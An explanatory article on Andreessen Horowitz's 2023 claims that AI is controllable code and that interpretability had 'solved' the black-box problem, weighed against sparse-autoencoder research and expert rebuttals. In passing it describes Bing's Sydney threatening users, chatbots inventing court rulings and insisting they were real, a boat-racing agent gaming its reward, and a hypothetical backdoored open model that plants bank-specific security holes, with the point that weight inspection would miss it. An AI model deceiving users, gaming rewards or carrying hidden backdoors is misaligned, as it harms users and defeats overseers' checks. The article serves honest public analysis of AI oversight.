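# Andreessen Horowitz's claims that AI is ordinary, controllable code and that its "black box" problem is solved

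## June 2023: Andreessen describes AI as code that people own and control

Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z, is an American venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. It uses outside investors' money to buy stakes in young technology companies and profits if those companies grow. Andreessen made his name in the 1990s with Mosaic, which Shin (2023) in *Fortune* calls the first widely used web browser, and then with the browser company Netscape. He also writes essays that people in his industry read closely. The best known before 2023 was "Why Software Is Eating the World", from 2011.

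In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on the firm's website on 6 June, Andreessen (2023) called AI "a computer program like any other" that people own and control. Between October and December of that year, a16z went further and told governments that recent advances had solved AI's "black box" problem. The problem is that people can see an AI system's inputs and outputs, but nobody can tell from its internal workings why it produced those outputs. Both statements supported a case against new rules for AI developers.

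The firm had a large financial interest in that argument. TIME, citing the technology publication The Information, counted 18 AI start-ups that a16z backed in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023. A legal notice under the essay attributes its views to Andreessen and not to the firm, but a16z's AI page in January 2024 listed the essay first, beneath a line about "our vision for the AI-enabled future". Andreessen was therefore writing about how governments should treat his own investments, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. He discounts AI safety researchers' warnings because they "are paid to be doomers". If a financial interest is a fair reason to discount their warnings, it is also a reason to discount his argument.

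Andreessen published the essay after a spring of public warnings about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. A week before the essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen explained his timing later that month in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, published in Ben Thompson's newsletter Stratechery. He said that a "hysterical freakout has arrived in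 Washington", and in Brussels, and that he could not let the demands for regulation go unanswered.

### The argument in steps

Most of the essay is about the good that AI will do and the motives of the people who fear it. The argument about what AI *is* takes up only a few sentences, in the opening and in the section on whether AI will kill us all. Laid out in order, it runs like this:

1. AI is a program. It "runs, takes input, processes, and generates output".
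2. It consists of mathematics and code, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people".
3. Animals, humans included, fight to survive because evolution shaped them to. AI did not evolve.
4. So AI has no aims of its own, and it will not decide to kill anyone.

Andreessen calls the contrary view a "category error", the mistake of applying an idea to a kind of thing it cannot fit, such as asking what colour Tuesday is. He writes that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

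Andreessen bases much of his policy argument on these few lines. He considers five risks: that AI will kill us, ruin society, take our jobs, deepen inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last. If AI is always a tool that somebody uses, the danger comes from the user, and the law already forbids hacking, theft and terrorism. He concludes that companies large and small should build "as fast and aggressively as they can", and that open source AI should face no regulatory barriers. He says executives who ask for regulation are mostly trying to set up a cartel. Ten days later, a16z released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), a conversation in which Andreessen and Casado, one of the firm's general partners, also argued that the free market should decide AI's future.

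### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, is a very long calculation. The computer first turns a piece of text into numbers. It then multiplies those by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, passes them through a simple function, and repeats these steps through dozens of layers. The last layer produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts over.

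Training sets the weights. At first they are random and the predictions are gibberish. The training program takes a passage of text, looks at the probability *p* that the model gave to the word that really came next, and works out an error, or loss, usually *L* = −ln *p*. If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3; at 0.5 it would be about 0.7. Calculus then gives, for each weight *w*, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program shifts every weight a little that way:

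*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers usually then train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, again by making small changes to its weights. This makes the model more helpful and polite.

People choose the design of the network, the data, the measure of error and the instructions to the raters, but they do not choose the value of any particular weight. *AI Is Not Software*, an online essay on this distinction, describes the result as numbers that "no human has directly chosen, or even seen". It also claims that the computer is not executing code that produces the output, which goes a little too far, because the computer executes code at every step. But this inference code is a general procedure for multiplying and adding,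 and it would also run on a different set of weights and give quite different answers.

Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released six weeks after Andreessen's essay, shows how little code a model needs relative to its weights. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights. A minimal program to run a model of this type takes between several hundred and a thousand lines, depending on the language and how much is left to existing libraries. A competent programmer can read that in an afternoon. The model has about 70 billion weights, and reading them at one per second without a break would take about 2,200 years. Even with a thousand lines of code, there are 70 million weights per line.

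Language models differ from ordinary software in more than size. Large operating systems run to tens of millions of lines, and nobody has read one of those from end to end either. But somebody wrote each line for a reason, so if the system misbehaves, an engineer can find the faulty line, see what its author was trying to do and correct it. A weight in Llama 2 is a small decimal fraction that nobody wrote, and no comment explains it. When a language model misbehaves, its developers normally train it some more and then test whether the behaviour has gone away.

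### Program, property, control

An AI system's inference code and training code are programs, and both run on ordinary computer hardware. The model as a whole is also a program if the word only means something that turns inputs into outputs, but we can conclude very little from that, because safe and unsafe systems both do so. Andreessen's argument depends on a stronger meaning, that a program does what somebody wrote it to do, and this doesn't apply to the weights.

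He explained his view more fully to Thompson in the Stratechery interview. As an engineer, he said, he starts by asking what AI is, and his answer is "math and code". He said that you can buy textbooks that explain it and that you can understand it as a machine. Good textbooks do exist, but they don't cover the weights of particular models. If developers trained one model to refuse requests for malware and another of identical design to supply it, the same textbook chapter would describe both, because the difference between them would be in their weights.

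Andreessen is right that people own AI, in the legal sense that companies license models and sell access to them. But legal ownership is little evidence of control. Owning a bull mainly makes the farmer the person to sue if it does damage. Owners of open-weight models also can't control the copies other people hold. Meta kept its rights in Llama 2, but it has no practical way to change or take back a copy on a stranger's private machine. Andreessen relies on this fact himself when he argues that a ban would be hopeless because AI "is like air" and only a world government seizing processors could stop its spread. So he can hardly mean that AI's owners or any public authority control what becomes of it. At most, he can mean that each copy does what the person running it wants.

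Whether people control AI has to be checked against how actual systems behave, and the answer also depends on what "control" covers. In 2023 the operator of a chatbot could switch it off and decide what to use it for, but predicting what it would do and stopping it from doing the wrong thing were harder. Andreessen keeps repeating that AI is controlled by people, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs wrote in an annotated copy of the essay, "but is it?" Language models had generated fake court decisions, followed by assurances that the decisions were real, though nobody had designed them to do this. Jacobs does not believe that AI will kill everyone, which makes his objection more useful, because it does not depend on superintelligence. The makers of these systems had not expected or planned for some of their behavior, which is enough to put "controlled by people" in doubt as a general description.

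Thompson had himself encountered Sydney, the internal name for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 threatened some of its users and urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. When Thompson brought this up, Andreessen laughed and moved on to an internet meme in which a monstrous AI cannot understand why a human is unafraid of it, and the human tells it to write an email. Andreessen's unconcern had some justification, since Microsoft capped the length of conversations within days and the worst of the behavior stopped. The evidence from 2023 suggests that developers often failed to foresee what their models would do but were able to limit the damage afterwards. This is a kind of control, but Microsoft had to work to get it, and it did not follow automatically from the chatbot being code.

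Andreessen gave Thompson an answer along these lines that is better than anything in the essay. He said that engineers build a technology, test it, find its risks and then work out how to contain them, and that people have handled every earlier technology this way. This is a reasonable account of how control comes about, but it assumes that the failures along the way stay small enough to learn from, which Hinton and the others doubted.

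### Aims that nobody wrote

The remaining step is from "AI did not evolve" to "AI has no aims". The essay says AI has no goals "because it's not alive". *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder in the newsletter of Point Nine, a rival venture firm, nominates that sentence for a prize for packing the most questionable assumptions into the fewest words. The criticism is fair, since a chess program is not alive either, but anyone who plays against one does well to treat it as trying to win.

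In the Stratechery interview, Andreessen gave an argument for this step. Thompson had asked whether chimpanzees might once have reassured each other about the arrival of cleverer humans, given how badly chimpanzees have fared since. Andreessen replied that evolution works through conflict, so everything it produces is wired for combat. He said machine intelligence has no such history and "has what we design into it."

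Andreessen's point about evolution is a good one. Some fears about AI do borrow from the way humans treat weaker animals and weaker peoples, and a language model has no ancestors who survived by fighting. He would be right if natural selection were the only source of dangerous aims. But a trained model contains more than what people designed into it. Its developers designed a procedure for reducing error, and anything that reduces the error can end up in the weights, whether or not the developers wanted it.

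An example OpenAI published in 2016 disproves the claim that something that did not evolve can only have the aims its makers intended. Its researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for points, assuming that scoring points would go with getting round the course. The program found a lagoon where it could steer in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it outscored human players. The program had not evolved and presumably had no wishes, yet its behaviour served an end its designers did not want. This is very far from a threat to human life, and nothing known in June 2023 showed that language models had dangerous aims.

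The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it can't pursue the goal once it stops running. His best-known example is an AI that sets out to make paperclips and consumes the world in the process. Andreessen, who told Thompson that the book reads like science fiction, thought the example contradicted itself, because a machine clever enough to outwit all of humanity would not be so stupid as to care only about paperclips. Thompson mostly agreed, but pointed out that Andreessen's own description of AI was similarly uneven, with superhuman intelligence but no will.

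Andreessen then said that one can refute the paperclip story today, because language models are already very good at moral reasoning. This reply weakens his own case more than Bostrom's. People who argue well about ethics don't always act well, and the same could be true of models. Also, nobody at OpenAI or Google coded moral reasoning; the models acquired it by training on human writing. If training can give a model one complex ability that no engineer wrote, Andreessen can't rule out others on the grounds that "it has what we design into it."

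Jacobs criticizes a similar shift in the essay. Early on, Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate"; some pages later, he describes AI as mere code that wants nothing. He could mean only that the tutor will act patiently, whatever goes on inside it. But the people he attacks can also make their claims about behaviour, because a system that acts as if it had a harmful aim does the same harm whether or not it really wants anything.

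In the essay, Andreessen also complains that the pessimists offer no testable hypothesis, so in the Stratechery interview Thompson asked him for his own. Andreessen answered that we have these systems today and asked, "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" Asked later what would change his mind, he said he would worry if an AI began to do devious things that it had decided on, such as building its own chip plants, developing its own fusion generator, or hiring a hitman to kill him and leaving a money trail. He was at least partly joking. But if the pessimists were making a real category error, no evidence could prove them right, just as no discovery could show that Tuesday is green. By naming evidence that would move him, Andreessen was treating "AI has no aims of its own" as a prediction about how these machines will behave, though his examples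 set a very high bar for giving it up.

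## October to December 2023: a16z tells governments that the black box is solved

Four months after the essay, Andreessen and his firm began making the same case to lawmakers, starting with the US Senate, and added the claim that AI's "black box" problem was solved. That autumn, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with invited guests. Fortune (2023) reported that the topics ranged from innovation and jobs to copyright and "doomsday scenarios". The guests also submitted written statements, which Schumer's office put online.

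Schumer had raised the black box problem himself in his 21 June speech launching the project. He called explainability "perhaps the greatest challenge we face on AI", because even experts don't always know why an algorithm gives the answer it does. He said companies should have to build systems that tell users, in simple terms, where an answer came from. An investor who opposed new rules had good reason to tell him that the industry had already solved the problem.

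### The four submissions

Andreessen spoke on 24 October at the second forum, which was about innovation. The US Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists him alongside the investor Steve Case, the head of the payments company Stripe, the director of a trade-union technology institute, and Stella Biderman, whose nonprofit EleutherAI releases open language models. In his written statement to the senators, Andreessen said that supporters of AI safety rules often point to the "blackbox" nature of AI models, but that recent advances had "solved" this problem.

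Six days later, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, according to the NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*. The order required developers of the largest new models to report their safety tests to the government. It also told the Commerce Department, which includes the NTIA, to study models whose weights anyone can download, but it did not ban them. By 3 November a16z had published an open letter protesting the order. McNamara (2023), an engineer who says he signed the letter, wrote that day in *Open Source AI* that it objected to definitions so broad that they could stifle open-source development.

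Andreessen, Horowitz and Casado signed the letter. So did Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta and had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, along with the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others. They told the president that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the black box problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the whole sentence on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, a view about as far from Andreessen's as any in this debate.

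The firm used the same sentence in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for its inquiry into large language models. The committee had asked for evidence between July and September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. The firm's submission came after the Biden letter and, judging by a copy in an online document library, no later than 8 January 2024. The firm adapted its American text for British readers, but not very carefully. One passage of Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* calls Britain the "technological beacon" that must keep ahead of China, but still begins "It's not hyperbole to assert that America's AI leadership is crucial".

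Casado again described the black box problem as "solved" on 6 December, at the Senate forum on risk and doomsday scenarios. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", and that this ensured the "integrity" of open-source models. He argued that restricting open-source AI would make the public less safe, hold back university research and leave a few large corporations in charge. He also warned that licensing AI developers would help China.

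In the same statement, Casado complained that people who warn of human extinction offer "minimal or no data", and he asked for "factual, data-driven analysis rather than speculative fears". He gave no data for his own claim and did not name the advances. The letter and the Lords evidence were just as vague, and If Anyone Builds It calls the advances "unspecified". The change from "solved" to "resolved" matters little, since a legislator would take either word to mean that the problem is over. Casado and Carmack both conceded in 2024 that the problem had not been solved.

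### Why the argument needed the claim

Casado made the claim at the end of an argument about open-source software, whose code anyone can read. With open code, he wrote, "Thousands, if not millions, of eyes pore over each line". He argued that they find the flaws quickly, which makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary". Programmers have said similar things about Linux and other free software for decades, usually quoting the developer Eric Raymond: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

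A senator who accepted all this could still have asked what people would learn by inspecting a language model. If nobody can follow how a model reaches its conclusions, millions of people can inspect it without finding the flaw, and their freedom to do so is no reason to go without regulation. The firm's only answer to this was its one-sentence claim that the black box problem had been solved, and without that claim, its argument that public inspection justifies lighter rules fails.

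Casado overstated the case even for ordinary software. In 2012 the makers of OpenSSL, an open-source program that much of the web used for encryption, released a version with an error that let attackers read passwords from a server's memory. Few people had examined the code, and nobody reported the error, later named Heartbleed, for two years. Once somebody noticed it, though, engineers could understand the code well enough to point to the faulty lines, explain that the programmer had forgotten to check the length of a request, and fix the mistake.

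People who download an open-weight model can read its inference code in this way, and they do find mistakes in it, but they can't do the same with the weights. If someone trained an open model to add a security hole to any program it wrote for one particular bank, no number of volunteers would discover this by reading the billions of numbers in its weights. They might discover it by running the model and checking the programs it produced, but only if one of them mentioned the bank. Public testing like this is useful, and open weights make it easier, but testers only learn about the cases they try.

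A better argument for openness is that researchers studying what goes on inside a model need to record its internal numbers as it works, change some of them and watch what happens. Companies that keep their weights private normally let outsiders see only the model's answers. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) cites work by Stephen Casper and colleagues on how auditors with access to a model's internals can run stronger attacks on it and interpret it more thoroughly. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* also argues that independent research speeds up the understanding of AI's risks.

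Casado came close to this argument in his passage on universities, which can't afford to build large models and have to study other people's. But the argument is strongest if the black box problem is still unsolved. If the industry had already solved it, the public would gain less from letting thousands of outside researchers work on it.

### What the "recent advances" may have been

The most likely candidate is a paper that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published on 4 October, less than three weeks before Andreessen's forum. This is a conjecture based mostly on the timing. In *EIS XIII* (2024), a critical post about Anthropic's interpretability research, Casper suggested a link between the company's publicity and a16z's claim. Commenters replied that Anthropic had never called the problem solved and that the error was a16z's, and Casper called their points "basically fair".

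It has long been hard to explain a neural network through its neurons, the small units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a number, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to get past this obstacle. One neuron in Anthropic's model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers suspected that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so stores each concept as a pattern spread across many of them. They called these patterns features.

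To find the features they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. Let **x** be the list of numbers that a layer's neurons produce for one word or piece of a word. The autoencoder rebuilds it as a sum:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ

Each **d** is one feature's fixed pattern across the neurons, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and **b** is a constant. Training minimizes the error in the rebuilt **x** plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the *f*s. The penalty makes nearly all the *f*s zero for any given word, and with so few features active, a person has some chance of working out what each one stands for.

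The researchers tried this on a single-layer language model with 512 of these neurons. They called it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". From 8 billion samples of its activity, they extracted sets of 512 to 131,072 features and studied one set of 4,096 closely.

Many of the features made sense. For instance, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the text on which one feature was active and 98% of the text on which it was strongly active. When the researchers switched that feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic. One researcher scored a sample of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not guess what it did. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

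This was good evidence that researchers could break a layer of a very small model into parts that people understand, but much weaker evidence that they understood the layer as a whole. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's version, they kept 79% of what the layer contributed to the model's predictions. With 131,072 features, they kept 94.5%. They warned readers to take such numbers with "a significant grain of salt", partly because not all the features were interpretable. They said the question they were "least able to answer" was how much of the layer their features explained. They also had no systematic way to tell good features from bad ones, and wrote that they were to some extent "wandering in the dark".

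Anthropic's researchers also did not know whether the method would work on the models that people use. They calculated that an autoencoder with a hundred features per neuron would need about 20 billion weights for one layer of 10,000 neurons, and that training it might cost more than training the model under study. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers with 28,672 comparable neurons in each, or about 2.3 million neurons in total, roughly 4,500 times as many as in Anthropic's experiment. Even with a full list of features, researchers would still have to find out how the features combine to produce the model's behavior.

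In *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, Anthropic named scaling up to much larger models as its next challenge, then wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". Someone who read only this announcement might conclude that the hard part was over, but Anthropic had yet to overcome that obstacle. It also wrote, "We understand the math of the trained network exactly", but added that it did not understand why the math leads to the behaviour. Andreessen's phrase "math and code" covers only the part that Anthropic did understand.

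*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), published by another team in September, applied the same method to a somewhat larger model. This paper may also have been what a16z had in mind, but it doesn't help the claim much, since the model had only six layers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the core of Anthropic's result on an open-source one-layer model, which supports the point about access to weights. He also found that more than half of his features were in a cluster of rarely active features that he could not interpret.

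Researchers in the field continued to treat its main problems as unsolved. Lee Sharkey, whom Anthropic's team had credited with focusing early on sparse autoencoders, was later the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). His co-authors include Chughtai, Nanda, three Anthropic researchers and Biderman, who was a guest at the same Senate forum as Andreessen.

Even if the method had worked on models of every size, somebody would still have had to apply it to a particular open model and find nothing wrong before vouching for that model's integrity. As of autumn 2023, nobody had done this for any language model in wide use.

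### Other evidence before the Senate and Parliament

A week before Casado's statement, the Senate held a forum on transparency and explainability, and two of its guests from North Carolina warned against black-box AI, as WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023) reported. One of them, Michael Capps, head of the software company Howso, opened his written statement to the US Senate (2023) with Schumer's remark about explainability and agreed with it. He wrote that how a neural network gets from its data to its predictions can be "virtually impossible to understand", even in networks with just a few neurons. He thought a black box was good enough for a customer-service chatbot, but not for decisions about parole, medical treatment, college admissions or credit.

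Capps also told the senators that transparent AI was already available, a claim similar to a16z's but about a different technology. Howso's software keeps the original records. To decide on a loan application, for example, it looks up the most similar past applications, so anyone can check which cases it relied on. This may be a good way to decide on loans, and Capps had a commercial reason to recommend it, but it doesn't explain anything about the neural networks inside Llama 2 or ChatGPT.

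The other guest was Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. a16z's claim could conceivably have referred to software that tries to explain a black-box model's decisions after the fact, which had existed for years. Rudin told the forum that these explanations "often are unfaithful to the black box" and "cannot be trusted". She recommended building models that people can understand from the start, which she said are just as accurate for tables of data and for images. She did not say this about language models, the kind a16z wanted to keep free of regulation.

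In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) published its report in early February. Some of it must have pleased a16z. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), a summary from a society for technology lawyers, the committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies bend the rules to suit themselves. Casado had given the Senate the same warning, and within days Horowitz called parts of Biden's order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" in an interview for Axios's *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). But people who worry about regulatory capture can still think that nobody understands how these models work.

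In *Governance of AI* (2024), the House of Commons science committee described the black box problem as perhaps "the most far-reaching" of the challenges that AI poses, because the reasoning behind some systems' recommendations "may be strictly unknowable". The committee pointed out that public policy mostly depends on being able to examine the reasons for a decision.

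## 2024: researchers reject the claim and two of its backers concede it

In May 2024, about half a year after a16z's submissions, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), its first attempt to use sparse autoencoders on a commercial model. The model was Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model, released that March. The method worked on a model of this size, which had been uncertain in 2023. This research had the best chance of justifying a16z's claim, but it came too late to be one of the "recent advances", and Templeton and colleagues thought that most of the work remained to be done.

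### Inside Claude 3 Sonnet

Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total, which the next layer reads. The researchers recorded this total at one point, halfway through the model's layers, for a large amount of text. They trained three autoencoders on it, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The largest had 256 times as many features as the largest in the 2023 experiment. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

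Many of the features stood for things a person would recognise. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another was active on mistakes in code, such as a misspelled variable name or a division by zero, but not on typing errors in English prose.

To find out whether the features affected what Claude did, the researchers changed them by hand. If **x** is the running total, **d** a feature's pattern and *f* how active the feature is, they could set the activity to a value *c* of their own choosing:

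**x** (new) = **x** + (*c* − *f*)**d**

The model then carried on from the altered numbers. With the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers turned the code-error feature up on correct code, Claude made up an error message. When they turned it far down on faulty code, Claude predicted what the code would have produced without the mistake. Changing a feature changed the behaviour in a way that matched its label, which is good evidence that people were not just reading meanings into the numbers.

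Templeton and colleagues also measured how much they had missed. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60% of them. Nearly two thirds of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that were. The autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the running total at this one point in the model, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

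Rare concepts were the hardest to find. The researchers estimated that if a concept appears once in a billion tokens, an autoencoder needs about a billion working features before one of them represents that concept alone. A combination of more common features might still reveal it, but someone would have to know which combination to look for. This seriously limits anyone's ability to vouch for an open model, because a planted flaw, such as a security hole meant for a single bank, would probably be rare too.

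Templeton and colleagues did not believe they had found "anywhere near" all the features, even in the middle layer, and thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short". Finding the rest in every layer with their method would take more computing than training Claude did. They also had no sure way to judge the features they had found, because an autoencoder's training score does not measure whether people can understand its features.

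The researchers also had trouble testing what a feature meant. They could show that when the bridge feature was strongly active, the text was almost always about the bridge. They had more trouble measuring how reliably the feature became active whenever the bridge came up, which matters more for safety. The team had found features connected with deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. For an inspector to pass a model because its deception feature stayed inactive, that feature would have to become active every time the model deceived somebody, and nobody had shown that it did. The researchers warned against reading too much into such features, because a model can represent the concept of lying without telling any lies.

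A few weeks later, OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4, from which it had extracted 16 million features. When it replaced GPT-4's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features left out much of what made GPT-4 better than its predecessors. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, summarised the work in a newsletter and noted the OpenAI team's view that interpretability was still far from a complete solution.

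### Nanda, Gao and Casper

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called a16z's claim "massively against the scientific consensus", as the journalists Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely reported that summer in *Lies and deception*. Yudkowsky and Soares's account of his objection on If Anyone Builds It includes the judgement that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Among those who signed the letter to Biden, this applies most obviously to LeCun, who had spent his career on neural networks.

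*If Anyone Builds It* reports that Leo Gao, who worked on autoencoders at OpenAI, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate" to say that people do not understand how neural networks work. He was describing the field in general and not necessarily answering a16z, but his view contradicts the firm's. Nanda and Gao had some professional interest in calling the problem open, since they were paid to work on it, but they had at least as much reason to advertise their successes. OpenAI would also have gained little from a reputation for selling something it did not understand.

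Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, put part of the blame on Anthropic. On the day *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared, he wrote that a16z's claim seemed to be one real-world consequence of how the company promoted its interpretability work. Two weeks earlier he had listed ten things the paper might achieve, and by his count it achieved three. He admired the experiments, but he wanted Anthropic to use its features on a practical job, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour, and show that they worked as well as existing methods. Anthropic had instead shown striking examples picked by its own researchers. He was starting to wonder whether the programme was partly "safety washing", meaning work that makes a company look careful without making its products safer.

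The commenters who defended Anthropic pointed to Chris Olah, who led its interpretability research and had told the *New York Times* that many challenges lay ahead. They also cited the paper's caveat that its method might not measure the right thing. One of them thought a16z had lied to governments rather than been misled. Casper accepted most of this but answered that when the public comes to believe a problem is solved, somebody should ask where the belief came from. He thought headlines such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had helped spread it.

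Casper and his critics both quoted material that Anthropic published in May 2024, which a16z can't have read the previous autumn. Casper would have done better to cite the October 2023 announcement, which described the remaining obstacle as "engineering rather than science", and his critics could have cited the many warnings in the accompanying paper. The announcement might well have left a busy reader too optimistic. But if a16z did rely on Anthropic's work, it was still mostly at fault, because a firm about to tell the Senate that a scientific problem is solved ought to read the paper, which contained many reasons not to say so.

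### The concessions

Carmack and Casado both gave up the claim on X (formerly Twitter). Lovely drew attention to their replies on 7 June 2024, so they conceded it on or before that day, roughly seven months after the letter to Biden.

According to If Anyone Builds It, Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". This is believable, since people often sign open letters because they agree with the general aim. But it weakens the letter as evidence of expert opinion, because a reader in the White House would have taken Carmack's and LeCun's names as a sign that people with technical knowledge endorsed its claims about the technology.

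Casado acknowledged, when pressed, that the statement was untrue. His concession matters more than Carmack's because he was a partner in the firm and had also made the claim in his own statement to the Senate.

Conceding the point in a reply on social media did not correct the evidence given to a legislature. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, to the best of their knowledge, neither a16z nor any of the signatories has contacted the American or British government to put the record right. They oppose the firm and might not hear of a private letter, but no public correction is known. In Britain a correction would have come late anyway, because the Lords committee had published its report in February. In 2025 a group of academics that included Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT told the US government the opposite in *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission on federal AI policy: "Currently, AI systems are black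 boxes".

The senators who had heard the claim don't seem to have believed it. In May 2024, Schumer and the three colleagues who ran the forums with him published a policy roadmap, which policy writer Dean Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. They wrote that where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works, "the opaque nature of some AI systems may be unacceptable". They encouraged Senate committees to consider transparency and explainability rules for high-risk uses, which is close to what Schumer had wanted before a16z told him the problem was solved.

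### Being able to read every weight

Some people who knew the research well did object to the phrase "black box". In late 2023 Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI, and Quintin Pope argued that neural networks are "white boxes". The term comes from computer security, where a white-box analyst can see a system's internals and a black-box analyst can see only its inputs and outputs. Anyone who has a model's weights can read and change any of them, which nobody can do with a human brain. A developer can adjust billions of connections directly, while parents and teachers have to work through what a child sees and hears.

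Belrose and Pope had a good point about control. Training depends on this access. Developers can also run a thousand identical copies of a model, repeat a conversation with one number changed, or go back to last week's version if this week's behaves badly.

A demonstration by Transluce, an independent research laboratory, shows how useful this can be. In 2024 people noticed that many language models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Transluce's researchers had recorded what kinds of text activated each part of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and had trained another model to summarise the results in English. When Llama got the question wrong, some of its most active parts were associated with the September 11 attacks, other dates, or Bible verses. As a date or verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, Llama gave the right answer.

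Yudkowsky applauded when he saw it, and writes on If Anyone Builds It that it was the first time he had seen anyone directly debug a language model's thinking. He adds that fixing the same mistake in a five-line Python program would have been trivial. The researchers also knew in advance that the answer was wrong, so they knew where to look. A volunteer checking an open model for hidden faults usually would not have that help.

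Someone can read a weight without knowing what it does. Biologists are in a similar position with DNA. They can read a person's genome letter by letter and edit it, but they can't explain how the letters produce most traits. Companies can build models they can't explain because training doesn't require anyone to know what the weights mean. Training also takes account only of the cases that developers measure, so if a model behaves badly only in a situation nobody tried, the measured error won't reflect the problem.

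Belrose wrote that if someone asked her why a language model had given one answer and not another, it might take her decades of work to find a reasonable and intuitive explanation. She disagreed with people who call models black boxes mostly about whether the difficulty of explaining their answers matters for controlling them.

So the white-box argument doesn't make a16z's sentence true. The firm had described the black box as a lack of transparency in "the logic behind their conclusions", and Belrose agreed that this logic was still obscure. Researchers have also always been able to read the weights of neural networks, so that required no recent advance.

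Ball agrees, writing in Hyperdimensional that everything inside a neural network can be measured "with perfect precision" but that we still don't understand the networks. He compares them to markets and living things, which work well though no one planned them, and writes, "Neural networks are not so much designed as they are grown." Andreessen had told Thompson that machine intelligence "has what we design into it". Ball also distrusts AI regulation, but he starts from nearly the opposite premise. He suspects that people will never be able to understand some of what happens in a network, and that making a model fully understandable might make it weaker. He therefore thinks that laws demanding perfect explanations will age badly.

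This is a better argument against such laws than a16z's, and it does not depend on a false statement. It may underestimate future research, and regulators can ask for less than a perfect explanation. It also does not support a16z's assurance about the integrity of open models. If nobody can ever fully explain these systems, buyers and governments will have to rely on testing them.

### The NTIA and California

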